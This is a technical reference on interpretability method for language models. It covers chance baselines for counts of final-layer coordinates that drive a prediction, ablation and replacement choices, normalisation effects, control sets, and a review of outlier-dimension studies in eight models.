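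In a dense Gaussian vector, about 55% of the coordinates hold 95% of the squared length, and about 12% hold half of it. These are the coordinates whose absolute values exceed t ≈ 0.59 and t ≈ 1.54 standard deviations, respectively.

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) interpret needing 51% to 54% of coordinates to reach the 95% threshold as a sign of sparsity, but a dense Gaussian vector would need only slightly more. They also cite a rotation control.

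Some measured values are much too low to be due to chance. *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck* examined the embeddings used to specify the output of eight image or audio generators. In five of the eight, the participation ratio on absolute values was between 1.5% and 2.3% of the dimensions, whereas a dense Gaussian vector would give 2/π, or 64%. But the embeddings within each of those five models were also nearly parallel, with average cosine similarities of 0.98 or more. The few large coordinates must therefore be much the same in all of a model's embeddings, and they probably have little to do with how those embeddings differ. An outlier dimension in a language model could have the same effect on the coordinates' contributions to a raw logit, and this can't be detected from the participation ratio alone.

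For a vector of 4,096 coordinates, the baselines are:

| Summary of the contributions | Value with no sparsity built in |
|---|---|
| Coordinates needed to reach the winning logit | about 120 (3%) |
| Coordinates needed to reach half the positive total | about 520 (13%) |
| Coordinates needed to reach half the squared total | about 510 (12%) |
| Coordinates needed to reach 95% of the squared total | about 2,270 (55%) |
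| Participation ratio | about 1,365 (33%) |
| Gini coefficient | 0.41 |
| Kurtosis | 3 |

### Is 11 to 90 a small number?

To compare the figure of 11 to 90 coordinates with chance, we would need to know how the author selected the coordinates, what threshold each had to reach, and which prompts the experiments used. The July 2025 post doesn't include these details. It refers readers to the author's code and full paper, which may contain them, but we did not find them. We can instead apply several plausible rules to the random readout model.

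| Rule for selecting coordinates | Count in the random readout model |
|---|---|
| Largest contributions that together reach the logit | about 120 |
| ... that together reach 80% of the logit | about 93 |
| ... that together reach half the logit | about 54 |
| Every contribution of at least 0.75% of the logit | about 79 |
| Every contribution of at least 1% of the logit | about 11 |
| Every contribution more than 2.3 standard deviations from the mean | about 88 |
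| Every contribution more than 3 standard deviations from the mean | about 11 |

Even without any sparsity, most of these rules give a count within or very near the range of 11 to 90. Raising the cut-off from 0.75% to 1% of the logit is enough to move the count from one end of that range to the other. Hurley and Rickard also object that counting values above a threshold gives a result that depends heavily on the threshold chosen.

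The figure would be more informative if it were the number of coordinates whose contributions add up to the full logit. A count of 90 would be only moderately below the 120 expected by chance, but a count of 11 would be far below it, because the eleven largest contributions in the random readout model supply only about 12% of the winning logit. Even then, we would have to rule out coordinates that raise every token's logit equally, since a single large one can reduce the count for a raw logit to one.

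The eightfold range is too wide for the random readout model under the full-logit rule, which would give counts between about 110 and 140 on nine prompts out of ten. The range could come from a cut-off rule, whose counts are much less stable, from real differences between prompts, or from combining models of different widths. A cut-off rule seems at least as likely as real differences between prompts, so the range is no better evidence for sparsity than the counts themselves.

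The models in the post may still be sparse, but the published count would look much the same if they weren't.

A count would be informative if its author fixed the rule and the prompts in advance and used a total that cancellation can't shrink, such as the sum of squared contributions. The target should be the logit difference from one or more named rivals. For example, if 50 coordinates typically held half the sum of squared contributions to the top token's lead over the runner-up, on 500 prompts chosen beforehand, the finding would be hard to dismiss because the dense baseline is about 510. A count of the coordinates needed to reach the full logit could also be informative if it were reported with the count expected by chance for the same model and prompts.

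### A baseline from the model's own weights

The random readout model is too simple to provide that last number exactly, because real activations vary in size. If they followed a Gaussian distribution, the count up to the winning logit would fall from about 120 to about 80, and the participation ratio from a third of the coordinates to a ninth. Outlier dimensions have much heavier tails than a Gaussian and would lower both numbers further. A participation ratio of 300 would therefore be remarkable compared with the simple baseline of 1,365, but not with one that accounts for this variation.

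The rows of the unembedding aren't independent, because related tokens tend to have similar rows. This reduces the effective number of independent tokens and makes the highest logit less extreme. If the 128,000 tokens behaved like 1,000 independent ones, the expected maximum would be 3.24 standard deviations instead of 4.45, and the count would be about 85.

Training has the opposite effect on the count. It is meant to align the final vector with the row of the right token, so a confident model may produce a logit well above the highest expected from 128,000 random rows. If the contributions are dense and their sum is 10 standard deviations above zero, it takes about 315 coordinates to reach that sum. A count of 120 on such a prompt would therefore be evidence of some concentration, even though it matches the random readout model's count.

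It is possible to allow for most of this by building the baseline from the model under study. The following procedure keeps the model's own activations, the spread of its own weights and the logit it actually produced:

1. Run the prompt and compute the normalised vector, leaving out γ. Fold γ into the unembedding, then subtract the vocabulary mean from each column. Record the predicted token's centred logit ℓ.
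2. For each coordinate, multiply the absolute activation by the standard deviation of its unembedding column. This gives sᵢ, the typical size of a contribution from that coordinate to an arbitrary token.
3. Draw a random contribution xᵢ for each coordinate from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation sᵢ.
4. Adjust the draws so that they add up to the real logit:

$$c_i = x_i + \frac{s_i^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}\left(\ell - \sum_j x_j\right)$$

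5. Compute the coverage count, the participation ratio or any other summary, and repeat steps 3 to 5 a thousand times.

If the real count is lower than nearly all of the thousand simulated ones, the contributions are more concentrated than the sizes of the activations and weights can explain. For a logit difference, step 2 would instead use the standard deviation of the differences between pairs of rows. The pairs should preferably be tokens that compete with each other, such as words for drinking vessels, because the differences between two random tokens could be spread over the coordinates quite differently.

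The procedure treats the coordinates as independent, but they aren't independent in a real unembedding. A simple check is to keep the weights fixed, flip the sign of each activation at random, find the token that now has the highest logit, and count again. This preserves the size of every coordinate's contribution to every token, and most of the similarity between related tokens, but removes the pattern of signs the model produced for this prompt. The new top token will usually have a lower logit than the real one, so this check doesn't account for the effect of training. If the real count is unusually low by both methods, it is probably not due to chance.

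Either calculation uses only the final vector and the unembedding, so it takes almost no extra compute once the model has run. The post that reported 11 to 90 includes no such comparison.

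## Removing coordinates, or keeping only them, at the final layer

Even if unusually few coordinates make large contributions, we have to remove them to find out whether the model would predict something else without them. The final layer is the easiest place to do this because no later layer can compensate for a missing value. It also takes little compute, since one run of the model gives us the final vector and every ablation after that is arithmetic on stored numbers. If σ stays fixed, setting a coordinate to zero just removes its contribution to each logit. Ablation also shows whether "cup" is still the most likely token and how the other probabilities change, which we can't see from the list of contributions.

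*The AI safety puzzle everyone avoids*, the LessWrong post that reported the figure of 11 to 90, mentions setting values to zero only among its next steps.

### The procedure

1. Before looking at any results, fix the rule for ranking coordinates, the set sizes, the replacement value and the treatment of σ.
2. Rank all d coordinates on a selection sample of a few thousand positions, for example by their average absolute contribution to the top token's lead over the runner-up. If the replacement values are means, calculate them on the same sample.
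3. Take a test sample from different documents. At each position, replace the k highest-ranked coordinates and compare the new prediction with the original one. This is the removal test.
4. At the same positions, put those k coordinates back and replace the other d − k. This is the keep-only test.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for sizes from 0 to d, such as 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, and again for the control sets described below.
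6. Plot the results of both tests against k.

The separate samples matter because any ranking partly reflects chance features of the texts it came from, which won't recur in new documents. This safeguard works only for a fixed set of coordinates. If each prediction has its own list, the list has to come from the prediction being tested, so the experiment needs a different control.

Plotting the whole range prevents researchers from reporting only the set size that looks best. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend considering the trade-off between circuit size and recovered performance, where recovering 80% of the performance with 1% of the components is more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. Researchers also need to show the two curves together. If the removal curve collapses within the first 50 coordinates but the keep-only curve stays low until 2,000, those 50 are necessary but far from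 sufficient.

The keep-only accuracy curve doesn't always start at zero. If we replace every coordinate with its mean, the final vector is the same at every position, so the model always predicts the same token. That prediction will sometimes be right if the token is a common word. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) ran removal and keep-only tests on eight models, using Wikipedia texts in which "the" and "a" alone make up 7.5% of the correct next tokens. The paper therefore also counted how many different tokens each ablated model predicted, to detect models that predicted only a few common words.

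### What to measure

Let p be the model's original probabilities and q the probabilities after ablation. Top-token agreement is the share of positions at which p and q have the same most likely token. The change in log-probability is log q_t − log p_t, where t is the token the intact model predicted. The KL divergence compares the probabilities of all tokens v in the vocabulary:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p_v \log\frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

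It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The next table shows three invented ablations of a model with three tokens, using natural logarithms.

| | "cup" | "glass" | "bowl" | Same top token? | Change in log-probability of "cup" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 50% | 40% | 10% | | | |
| Ablation A | 50% | 5% | 45% | yes | 0 | 0.68 |
| Ablation B | 90% | 8% | 2% | yes | +0.59 | 0.51 |
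| Ablation C | 44% | 46% | 10% | no | −0.13 | 0.01 |

Ablation A preserves the top token and its probability, but "bowl" is now almost as likely as the top token and "glass" is unlikely. This change shows up only in the KL divergence. Ablation C changes the top token, although the distribution hardly changes. Judged by top-token agreement alone, A would be a complete success and C a complete failure.

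Something like ablation B happens in real models. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) replaced the activations of single neurons in the last layer of LLaMA2 7B with their means, at 4,000 token positions. For one group of neurons, this changed the entropy of the output (how widely the model spreads its probability) but rarely the top token. These "entropy neurons" work the same way as the confidence neurons in GPT-2, and also appear in Pythia, Phi-2 and Gemma models.

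Raw probabilities are harder to interpret because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree. But damage that makes the model worse at everything can lower the competing token's logit and look like an improvement. Checking the two logits separately reveals this.

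The choice of metric has changed findings. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, searched GPT-2 Small for the attention heads that help it complete sentences with the right name. Two heads are known to work against the correct answer. When the researchers swapped one name in the prompt for another, they detected only one of these heads by measuring the answer's probability, but both by measuring the logit difference or the KL divergence.

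A test of a claim about the model's prediction should compare the ablated model's output with the intact model's prediction, rather than with the word that came next in the text. Otherwise an ablation that happens to correct one of the model's errors would count in favour of the coordinates that remain. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give this as one reason to measure the KL divergence from the intact model. No part of the model can then score better than the whole. This measure also needs less data, because the intact model gives a probability for every token at each position, while the text shows only one next word.

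### What to put in place of a removed value

A coordinate always has some value, so we can only remove it by replacing that value with another. Li and Janson distinguish two ways the replacement can harm the prediction. "Deletion" removes information about the input, which is the intended effect. "Spoofing" inserts false information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or respond in ways it never did in training.

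They illustrate this with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. Two experiments remove the same information from that component but give different losses. If we delete the information, a sensible classifier gives each label a probability of 50%, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If we insert the component's value from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label, and the loss is infinite.

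The four common replacements answer different questions.

| Replacement | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Does the prediction need this coordinate to differ from zero? | The coordinate may never be near zero in normal use |
| Mean | Does it matter how this prompt's value differs from the usual one? | Constant effects stay in place, and the mean may be a value that never occurs |
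| Value from another input | Does it matter that the value comes from this prompt and not the other one? | The new value brings information about the other prompt |
| Optimised constant | How well can the rest do without any information from this coordinate? | The constant can do part of the work itself |

Suppose a coordinate is usually about 60 and varies by only 2 from prompt to prompt. Setting it to zero may ruin the prediction, while setting it to its mean may change almost nothing. Both results are correct, because the model relies on the coordinate being large, but its value carries little information about the current prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) makes the same distinction, noting that replacing a value with the mean or with another input's value removes only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. If "rests on a few coordinates"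 means that those coordinates distinguish this prediction from others, setting them to their means is the better test.

Zero is the easiest replacement to implement, but there is usually no reason to treat it as neutral. For this reason, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zeros for its main experiments and repeats them with means. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried both when cutting a model down to the parts needed for one task. It found zeros "too aggressive" because the smaller model had to keep more components to perform well. A keep-only test with zeros can therefore overstate how many parts a task needs. At the final layer it can also understate the number, as the five-coordinate calculation below shows.

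Replacing coordinates with their means also has problems. If a coordinate is 3 on half of all prompts and −3 on the other half, its mean is 0, a value it never takes. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes using the most common value instead, because neuron activations often cluster around one peak. The sample of prompts used to compute the means should also have many different answers. If the answer to every prompt in the sample is "cup", the mean vector points towards "cup", and a keep-only test will succeed however few coordinates we keep.

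Values from another input are at least ones the model produces naturally, including any extreme ones, so *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes substituting them as probably the most principled method. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend choosing the second prompt carefully. For example, exchanging activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the parts of the model that handle the difference between the two people. It can't find the parts that make the model answer with a country, because the model uses those parts for both prompts. Li and Janson object that such pairs are hard to construct outside simple tasks. A mixture of two natural vectors also isn't necessarily natural, since a model's activations are so closely related that changing almost any of them alone creates a combination the model doesn't produce naturally.

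Li and Janson's method sets the component to whichever constant minimises the loss. They tested all 156 attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 Small on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the loss with the optimised constant was 11% of the loss with zero, 33% of that with the mean and 18% of that with another input's value. All four methods remove the component's information completely, so the extra loss from the other three must be due to spoofing. The choice of constant also matters in keep-only tests. When 1,000 connections were kept on the same task, the best subnetwork's loss was 62% lower with optimised constants than with means.

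Optimising the constants helps less at the final layer. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant when the output is linear in the component and the loss is squared error. With σ frozen, the logits are linear in the normalised coordinates, so the mean normalised value minimises the average squared error in every logit. An optimised constant can still reduce the KL divergence, because the softmax is not linear. A test that keeps only 50 coordinates has 4,046 constants to optimise, which together can raise the logits of common words on every prompt. The fair comparison is therefore with a model that keeps no coordinates and has its constants optimised in the same way.

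### The normalisation trap

Removing a large coordinate before the normalisation also enlarges the others, as in the earlier example with four coordinates. Suppose one coordinate is 60 and the other 4,095 have a root mean square of 1. Then

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{60^2 + 4095}{4096}} \approx 1.37$$

If we set the large coordinate to zero, σ falls to almost exactly 1, which raises the normalised value of each of the other 4,095 coordinates by about 37%. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of removing the large coordinate.

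Suppose also that "cup" leads "glass" by 2 logits and that the large coordinate contributes equally to both. The table shows the probability of "cup" when these are the only two tokens. The last two rows set every coordinate to zero except 50 ordinary ones, which together give "cup" a lead of 0.3.

| | σ | Lead of "cup" | Probability of "cup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact vector | 1.37 | 2.00 | 88% |
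| Large coordinate removed, σ frozen | 1.37 | 2.00 | 88% |
| Large coordinate removed, σ recomputed | 1.00 | 2.74 | 94% |
| Only 50 ordinary coordinates kept, σ frozen | 1.37 | 0.30 | 57% |
| Only 50 ordinary coordinates kept, σ recomputed | 0.11 | 3.72 | 98% |

The last row shows that a keep-only test can mislead. The 50 coordinates barely favour "cup", but dividing them by a much smaller σ makes them about twelve times as large, so the prediction is more confident than the intact model's. If only one coordinate is kept, its normalised value before γ is always 64 or −64 (the square root of 4,096 is 64), depending only on its sign.

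Freezing σ avoids this. We save σ from the intact run and use it to normalise the ablated vector. If the ablated coordinates are set to zero, this is equivalent to removing them after the normalisation. Freezing σ measures what the coordinates contributed directly to the logits, while recomputing it shows what the model would output if the final vector really had those values, including the effect of its changed length.

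Stolfo and colleagues used both methods to show how entropy neurons work. In GPT-2 Small, they replaced each neuron's activation with its mean across 25,600 tokens and measured the change in loss, either freezing the denominator of the final LayerNorm or letting it change. The choice made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. It made a large difference for six entropy neurons, and in some cases freezing the denominator removed most of the effect on loss. A researcher who measured only with the denominator frozen would conclude that these neurons hardly matter.

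Both are therefore worth running. In a model with RMSNorm, changing σ rescales all the logits equally, so the choice affects the log-probability and KL divergence but not the top token. In a model whose final LayerNorm adds a learned constant β, such as Pythia, β's contribution to each logit doesn't rescale, so the choice can also change the top token.

The replacement value also affects how much σ changes. If the large coordinate is 62 on a given prompt and we set it to its mean of 60, σ changes by less than 2%. In a keep-only test, however, replacing thousands of ordinary coordinates with their means still shortens the vector, because those means are near zero. Using values from another prompt mostly preserves the vector's length, but it also carries over that prompt's prediction.

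### Five coordinates can make any token win

A keep-only test is easy to pass if we choose the coordinates separately for each token, even though the test discards nearly the whole vector. The following calculation is original to this reference and uses the random readout model, in which no coordinate is more important than any other.

Choose any target token. Its 4,096 contributions are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The largest averages about 3.6 and the next four about 3.4, 3.2, 3.1 and 3.1, so the five add up to about 16.4. Now set all the other coordinates to zero. We chose these five for the target, not for its rivals, so every other token's logit is a sum of five ordinary Gaussian numbers, with a standard deviation of √5. The best of 128,000 such logits is typically

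$$4.45 \times \sqrt{5} \approx 10$$

The target wins easily. The same calculation for other set sizes gives:

| Coordinates kept | Target's logit | Best rival's logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 10.2 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 16.4 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 30.9 | 14.1 |

Two coordinates are usually enough for the target token to rank first, and three almost always are. With five, the margin is wide enough for nearly every token in the vocabulary. Another token would have to score more than seven standard deviations above average to outrank a typical target.

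The model's original prediction makes little difference. The least likely of the 128,000 tokens has a logit of about −285, which lowers each of its coordin

contributions by only 0.07 on average. Its five largest contributions still add up to about 16.0, so keeping only those five coordinates out of 4,096 can make this token the prediction.

The five coordinates restore the top token but not the other tokens' logits. In this model, the correlation between those tokens' original and new logits is √(5/4,096), or about 0.035. Even with 120 coordinates it would be only 0.17. The KL divergence would reveal this failure, but top-token agreement would not, because it would be perfect.

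Picking the coordinates also makes the removal test easy to pass. The winning token leads the runner-up by only about 14, and its four or five largest contributions add up to that much. Removing them usually changes the prediction, so the same few coordinates would appear both necessary and sufficient in this dense model.

The number of coordinates we need to keep depends heavily on what replaces the discarded ones. In the same dense model, 5 picked coordinates are enough for the target to win if we set the rest to zero, but it takes about 120 on average if we fill the rest with values from an unrelated prompt. The target then has to beat that prompt's winning token, which has a logit of about 285. The number of coordinates needed is typically between 90 and 160, depending on how well the target scores on the other prompt.

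A fixed set of coordinates, chosen without regard to the token, is much less likely to preserve the prediction. If we keep a fraction f of the coordinates this way, the winner's logit shrinks to about f times its original value, but the spread of the other logits shrinks only to √f times. With 90% of the coordinates kept, the winner's logit is about 256, and the best rival's is usually a little above 260. In the random readout model, then, a fixed set must contain more than nine tenths of the coordinates before it usually preserves the prediction. Chance could not explain a result in which 50 coordinates chosen on one sample preserved most predictions on another.

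### The arbitrary-target control

For sets picked separately for each prediction, we can measure how much the picking achieves by itself:

1. For each prompt, choose an arbitrary target, such as the token that the model predicted on an unrelated prompt. This ensures that the arbitrary targets are about as common as the real predictions.
2. Rank the coordinates for that target by exactly the same rule.
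3. Keep the top k, with the same replacement values and treatment of σ, and record how often the arbitrary target wins.
4. Plot this curve beside the one for the real predictions.

Suppose the model predicts "cup" after "She poured the milk into the", and the arbitrary target is "Tuesday". If four coordinates are enough for "cup" and four others are enough for "Tuesday", the test shows only that, for any word, we can find a few coordinates that favour it. If "cup" needs four and "Tuesday" needs 60, the vector contains a few coordinates that favour "cup" unusually strongly.

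Training raises the logit of the predicted token, but this alone wouldn't produce such a large gap. If the winning logit in the random readout model were 10 standard deviations above zero instead of 4.45, the increase would still come from all 4,096 coordinates, so the five largest contributions would add up to about 17.2, compared with 16.4 for an arbitrary target.

The exact numbers will differ in a real model, where coordinates picked for "cup" also raise the logits of related tokens such as "cups", so the control should be measured on the model under study rather than relying on the figure of five.

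An arbitrary target doesn't help with the removal test, because the model wasn't predicting that token. Instead, we can flip the signs of the activations at random, as in the previous section, then find the new top token and apply the same picking rule to it. If displacing that token takes as many removals as displacing the real one, the result is no evidence of sparsity. The top token's lead should be similar in both cases, because a token that is barely ahead is easy to displace.

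### Matched control sets

The simplest control for a fixed set of coordinates is a random set of the same size. Without it, we might conclude that the chosen coordinates matter when removing any 50 would do the same damage. Macocco and colleagues used ten such random sets for each model. Several draws are essential because a single random set might happen to include an important coordinate.

If the chosen coordinates are unusually large, the control needs to match them in magnitude as well as number. Removing them takes away much more of the vector than removing the same number of ordinary coordinates, and almost any large disturbance might harm the prediction. Without a control matched in magnitude, we could mistake the effect of a large disturbance for evidence that what the coordinates encode is important. The control should match the squared length removed when coordinates are set to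 zero, and the variance when they are replaced with their means, since the variance determines how far the values move.

An extreme coordinate may have no match. In the earlier example, the coordinate with a value of 60 has a squared length of 3,600, which is 88% of the squared length of the other 4,095 coordinates combined. In that case, we can compare removing the coordinate with moving the vector the same distance along a random direction, which keeps the disturbance the same size but spreads it over all the coordinates.

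Coordinates with equally large activations can have very different effects on the logits because their unembedding weights differ. We can account for this by choosing control sets with matching sᵢ, the typical size of a coordinate's contribution, calculated as in the previous section. If removing the chosen set does no more damage than removing a matched control set, the chosen set has a strong influence on logits in general, but there is no evidence that it contains special information about the predicted token.

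The control shouldn't be matched on actual contributions to the predicted token's lead. If σ is frozen and removed coordinates are set to zero, removing either of two sets with the same total contribution to the lead of "cup" over "glass" reduces that lead by exactly the same amount. The chosen set and the control would then look equally important for any model, sparse or not.

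## Whether the same coordinates matter for many tokens

Suppose 50 coordinates are enough to make "cup" the top prediction in one sentence, and 50 are enough to make "Tuesday" the top prediction in another. If the two sets differ, the model may still use its whole vector, with different coordinates mattering for different predictions. If they are the same, most of the vector would be unused at the last step, which would be a much stranger finding. In a middle case, the set depends on the token but not on the sentence, so "cup" always relies on the same 50. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the sets from many predictions.

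### Overlap and union

Two random sets of 50 coordinates from 4,096 share, on average,

$$\frac{50 \times 50}{4096} \approx 0.6$$

coordinates. Nearly half of all such pairs share at least one, but only about one pair in 300 shares four or more. We can also ask how many different coordinates appear in n lists taken together. For random lists of k coordinates, the expected size of this union is

$$U(n) = d\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)^n\right]$$

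which is about 2,900 for 100 lists of 50. Plotting the union against n gives a union curve. It keeps climbing if each prediction has its own coordinates and levels off early if all of them draw on a small pool.

The average overlap is not enough without the curve, as the next table shows for d = 4,096.

| How the lists of 50 arise | Average overlap of two lists | Union of 10 lists | Union of 100 lists |
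|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 4,096 | 0.6 | 470 | 2,900 |
| 12 coordinates in every list, the other 38 at random | 12.4 | 380 | 2,490 |
| At random from a pool of 200 | 12.5 | 190 | 200 |
| The same 50 every time | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The lists with 12 constant members overlap about as much as the lists drawn from a pool of 200. But over 100 predictions, the model with 12 constant coordinates uses most of its vector, while the model with the pool never uses more than 200 coordinates. Counting how often each coordinate appears also distinguishes the two models. In the first, 12 coordinates appear in all 100 lists and the rest appear in about one list each. In the second, every coordinate in the pool appears in about 25 lists.

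Real coordinates differ in size, and one with large activations will appear in many lists for that reason alone. The simulated contributions described earlier keep each coordinate's typical size, so they give a fairer baseline for both numbers. Sharing that is no greater than this baseline still counts toward whether a few coordinates supply most of the logits, but it gives no reason to think that the shared coordinates carry information that all those predictions need.

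Repeated tokens cause a larger error. In the random readout model, two lists for the same token in unrelated sentences share about 30 of their 50 coordinates, because the token's largest unembedding entries are the same both times. In a sample where the model often predicts "the", the average overlap would be high even without any sparsity. It is better to compare lists for different tokens and look at repeated predictions of one token separately.

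### Documents, not positions

A set of coordinates that is supposed to serve the whole model should also work on text that wasn't used to choose it. One way to check is to find the 200 coordinates that appear most often in the lists from half of the documents, then count how many of the 50 coordinates in each list from the other half are among them. Random lists would average 2.4. If the model really uses a pool of 200, the count should be close to 50.

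The split has to be by document because positions in the same document aren't independent. In an article about warships, the model predicts "ship" again and again, so 1,000 positions from ten articles provide much less evidence than 1,000 positions from 1,000 articles. Error bars also have to be calculated by document, for the same reason. The usual method is to draw whole documents with replacement until there are as many as in the original sample, recalculate the result, and repeat this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval.

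Resampling documents with replacement works for accuracy. It also works for the overlap if one leaves out pairs of lists from the same document, since a document drawn twice would otherwise be compared with itself. It doesn't work for the union, because each resample omits about 37% of the documents and so misses some of their coordinates. For the union, it is safer to draw many samples of, say, 100 documents from a much larger collection, without replacement within each sample.

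### Outlier dimensions in eight models

The best evidence for a fixed set of coordinates at the final layer comes from Macocco and colleagues. Their paper appeared at the BlackboxNLP workshop in November 2025 under a new title, *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, but the figures here are from the preprint. The researchers took 50,000 non-overlapping 101-word fragments from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model read the first 100 words of each fragment and had to predict the first token of the last word.

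An activation counts as extreme if its absolute value is in the top 1% of all the model's last-layer activations over all 50,000 fragments. An outlier dimension is one whose median activation is extreme, so it has an extreme value on at least half of the inputs. Since only 1% of all values are extreme, at most 2% of the dimensions can qualify, which is about 80 in a model with 4,096. A model could also have none. If all dimensions were equally active and varied independently, each would be extreme on only about 1% of the inputs, and none would qualify.

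All eight models had some. The researchers then set the outlier dimensions to zero and, in a second run, set everything else to zero.

| Model | Width | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact | Outliers removed | Only outliers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4,096 | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% |
| Pythia-12B | 5,120 | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% |
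| OLMo2-13B | 5,120 | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen-14B | 5,120 | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% |
| StableLM-12B | 5,120 | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-9B | 3,584 | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% |
| OPT-13B | 5,120 | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% |

Removing an equal number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%, and keeping only random ones left it below 0.1%. In Llama-3-8B, then, 0.3% of the coordinates account for a loss of 7.4 percentage points, or at least 15% of the predictions that the intact model gets right. (The loss could be larger, since some wrong predictions may have become right.)

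The controls match the outlier dimensions in number but not in size, and the outliers in each model average at least eight standard deviations above the mean absolute activation. The damage could therefore come from the size of the change alone. The two exceptions in the table, OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, make this less likely because they have the most extreme outliers, at 29 and 17 standard deviations, yet show almost no damage. Still, these are different models with fewer outliers, so a control of matched size within Llama or Qwen would be more convincing.

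The researchers don't describe a separate test sample. This matters less than it would for a list ranked by contribution, because they chose the dimensions by their size rather than their effect on accuracy. With 50,000 fragments, the standard error of an accuracy is about 0.2 points if the fragments are independent, and somewhat larger if many come from the same articles. In either case, the drops in the first six models are far too large to be noise.

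### Before or after the final normalisation

The paper doesn't explicitly say whether the zeros went in before or after the final normalisation, but two details suggest it was after. The paper computes logits by multiplying the last-layer activations directly by the unembedding. It also lists the final normalisation's weights and biases among the causes of large outlier values, and they could only affect those values if the values were measured after the normalisation.

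The surprisal figures (minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct token) are consistent with this. With only 12 random dimensions kept, the median surprisal in Llama-3-8B was 11.7, and the first and third quartiles were also 11.7. A uniform guess among its 128,256 tokens would give 11.8. If the model had normalised the vector again after the ablation, σ would have been smaller, giving the 12 surviving values a root mean square of about 18 before multiplication by γ. The logits would have been far from uniform, and the surprisal would have varied from prompt to prompt.

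The removal test therefore subtracts exactly the direct contributions of the outlier dimensions and leaves the others unchanged. The order does not affect the accuracies of the five models with RMSNorm, because a change in σ rescales all logits equally. It does affect which coordinates count as outliers, since the term here means those that are large after multiplication by γ. As the earlier section on contributions explained, a large γ can go with small unembedding entries, so an outlier can contribute little to any logit.

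In Pythia, OPT and StableLM, the normalisation also adds a learned constant, β. Setting a coordinate to zero after this step also removes its β, which was never in the residual stream. In Pythia-12B, 39 dimensions have unusually large values of β and 20 of them are outlier dimensions, so part of the model's loss of 8.7 points could come from removing β. Subtracting β's contribution first would show how much of the loss it accounts for.

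### Why removing them hurts

Macocco and colleagues conclude that the outlier dimensions make the model predict common words. With only its 12 outlier dimensions left, Llama-3-8B predicted 150 different tokens on the 50,000 fragments, compared with 2,367 when only 12 random dimensions were left and 8,034 when the model was intact. It most often predicted "in", the comma, the opening bracket and "and". OLMo2-13B predicted "the" for 21,532 of the fragments. Removing the outliers instead raised the number of different tokens Llama-3-8B predicted to 12,030.

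They also compared how often each model predicts a token with how common the token is in the corpus, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that predictions rise in proportion to frequency. The slope for the intact Pythia-12B is 1.35, so the model predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. Without the outliers, the slope is 0.74 and the model predicts common tokens too rarely. In Llama-3-8B, removing the outliers lowers the slope from 1.26 to 0.86. The slope fell in every model except StableLM-12B.

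Pythia-12B's outliers supported "the" even in contexts where the model predicted "States". They added about 5 to the logit of "the", about as much as when the model predicted "the", and only a modest amount to the logit of "States". The model predicted "States" because the other 5,084 dimensions added even more to that token's logit. The same pattern held on average for other tokens and for the other models whose outliers favour common words.

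An invented example shows what this implies for the two tests.

| | "the" after "He walked into" | "Parliament" after "He walked into" | "the" after "in the United" | "States" after "in the United" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier dimensions | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| All other dimensions | 9 | 11 | 3 | 16 |
| Logit | 14 | 12 | 8 | 17 |

Without the outliers, the first prediction changes to "Parliament" and the second stays "States". With only the outliers, the model predicts "the" both times. This is correct the first time, but the model would have predicted "the" after any other words too.

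If the outlier activations hardly vary, their whole contribution amounts to a fixed bonus for each token. Writing O for the set of outlier dimensions and ū for a coordinate's average normalised value, we get

$$\ell_t \approx b_t + \sum_{i \notin O} u_i W_{t,i}, \qquad b_t = \sum_{i \in O} \bar{u}_i W_{t,i}$$

The bonus b is large for "the" and small for "States". It could be stored as a separate list with one number per token, but many current models have no such list in the readout. The paper's ablations all set coordinates to zero, which removes the bonus. Setting them to their means would keep it. If accuracy in Llama-3-8B stayed near 49% with the 12 coordinates set to their means, those coordinates would matter as a constant and carry little information about the input sentence.

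In OLMo2-13B, the outliers lower the logits of all the tokens studied, including "the". But they lower the logits of common tokens less, so they still favour those tokens. Looking at a single logit would miss this effect, which is why one should compare tokens here.

### The models that don't fit

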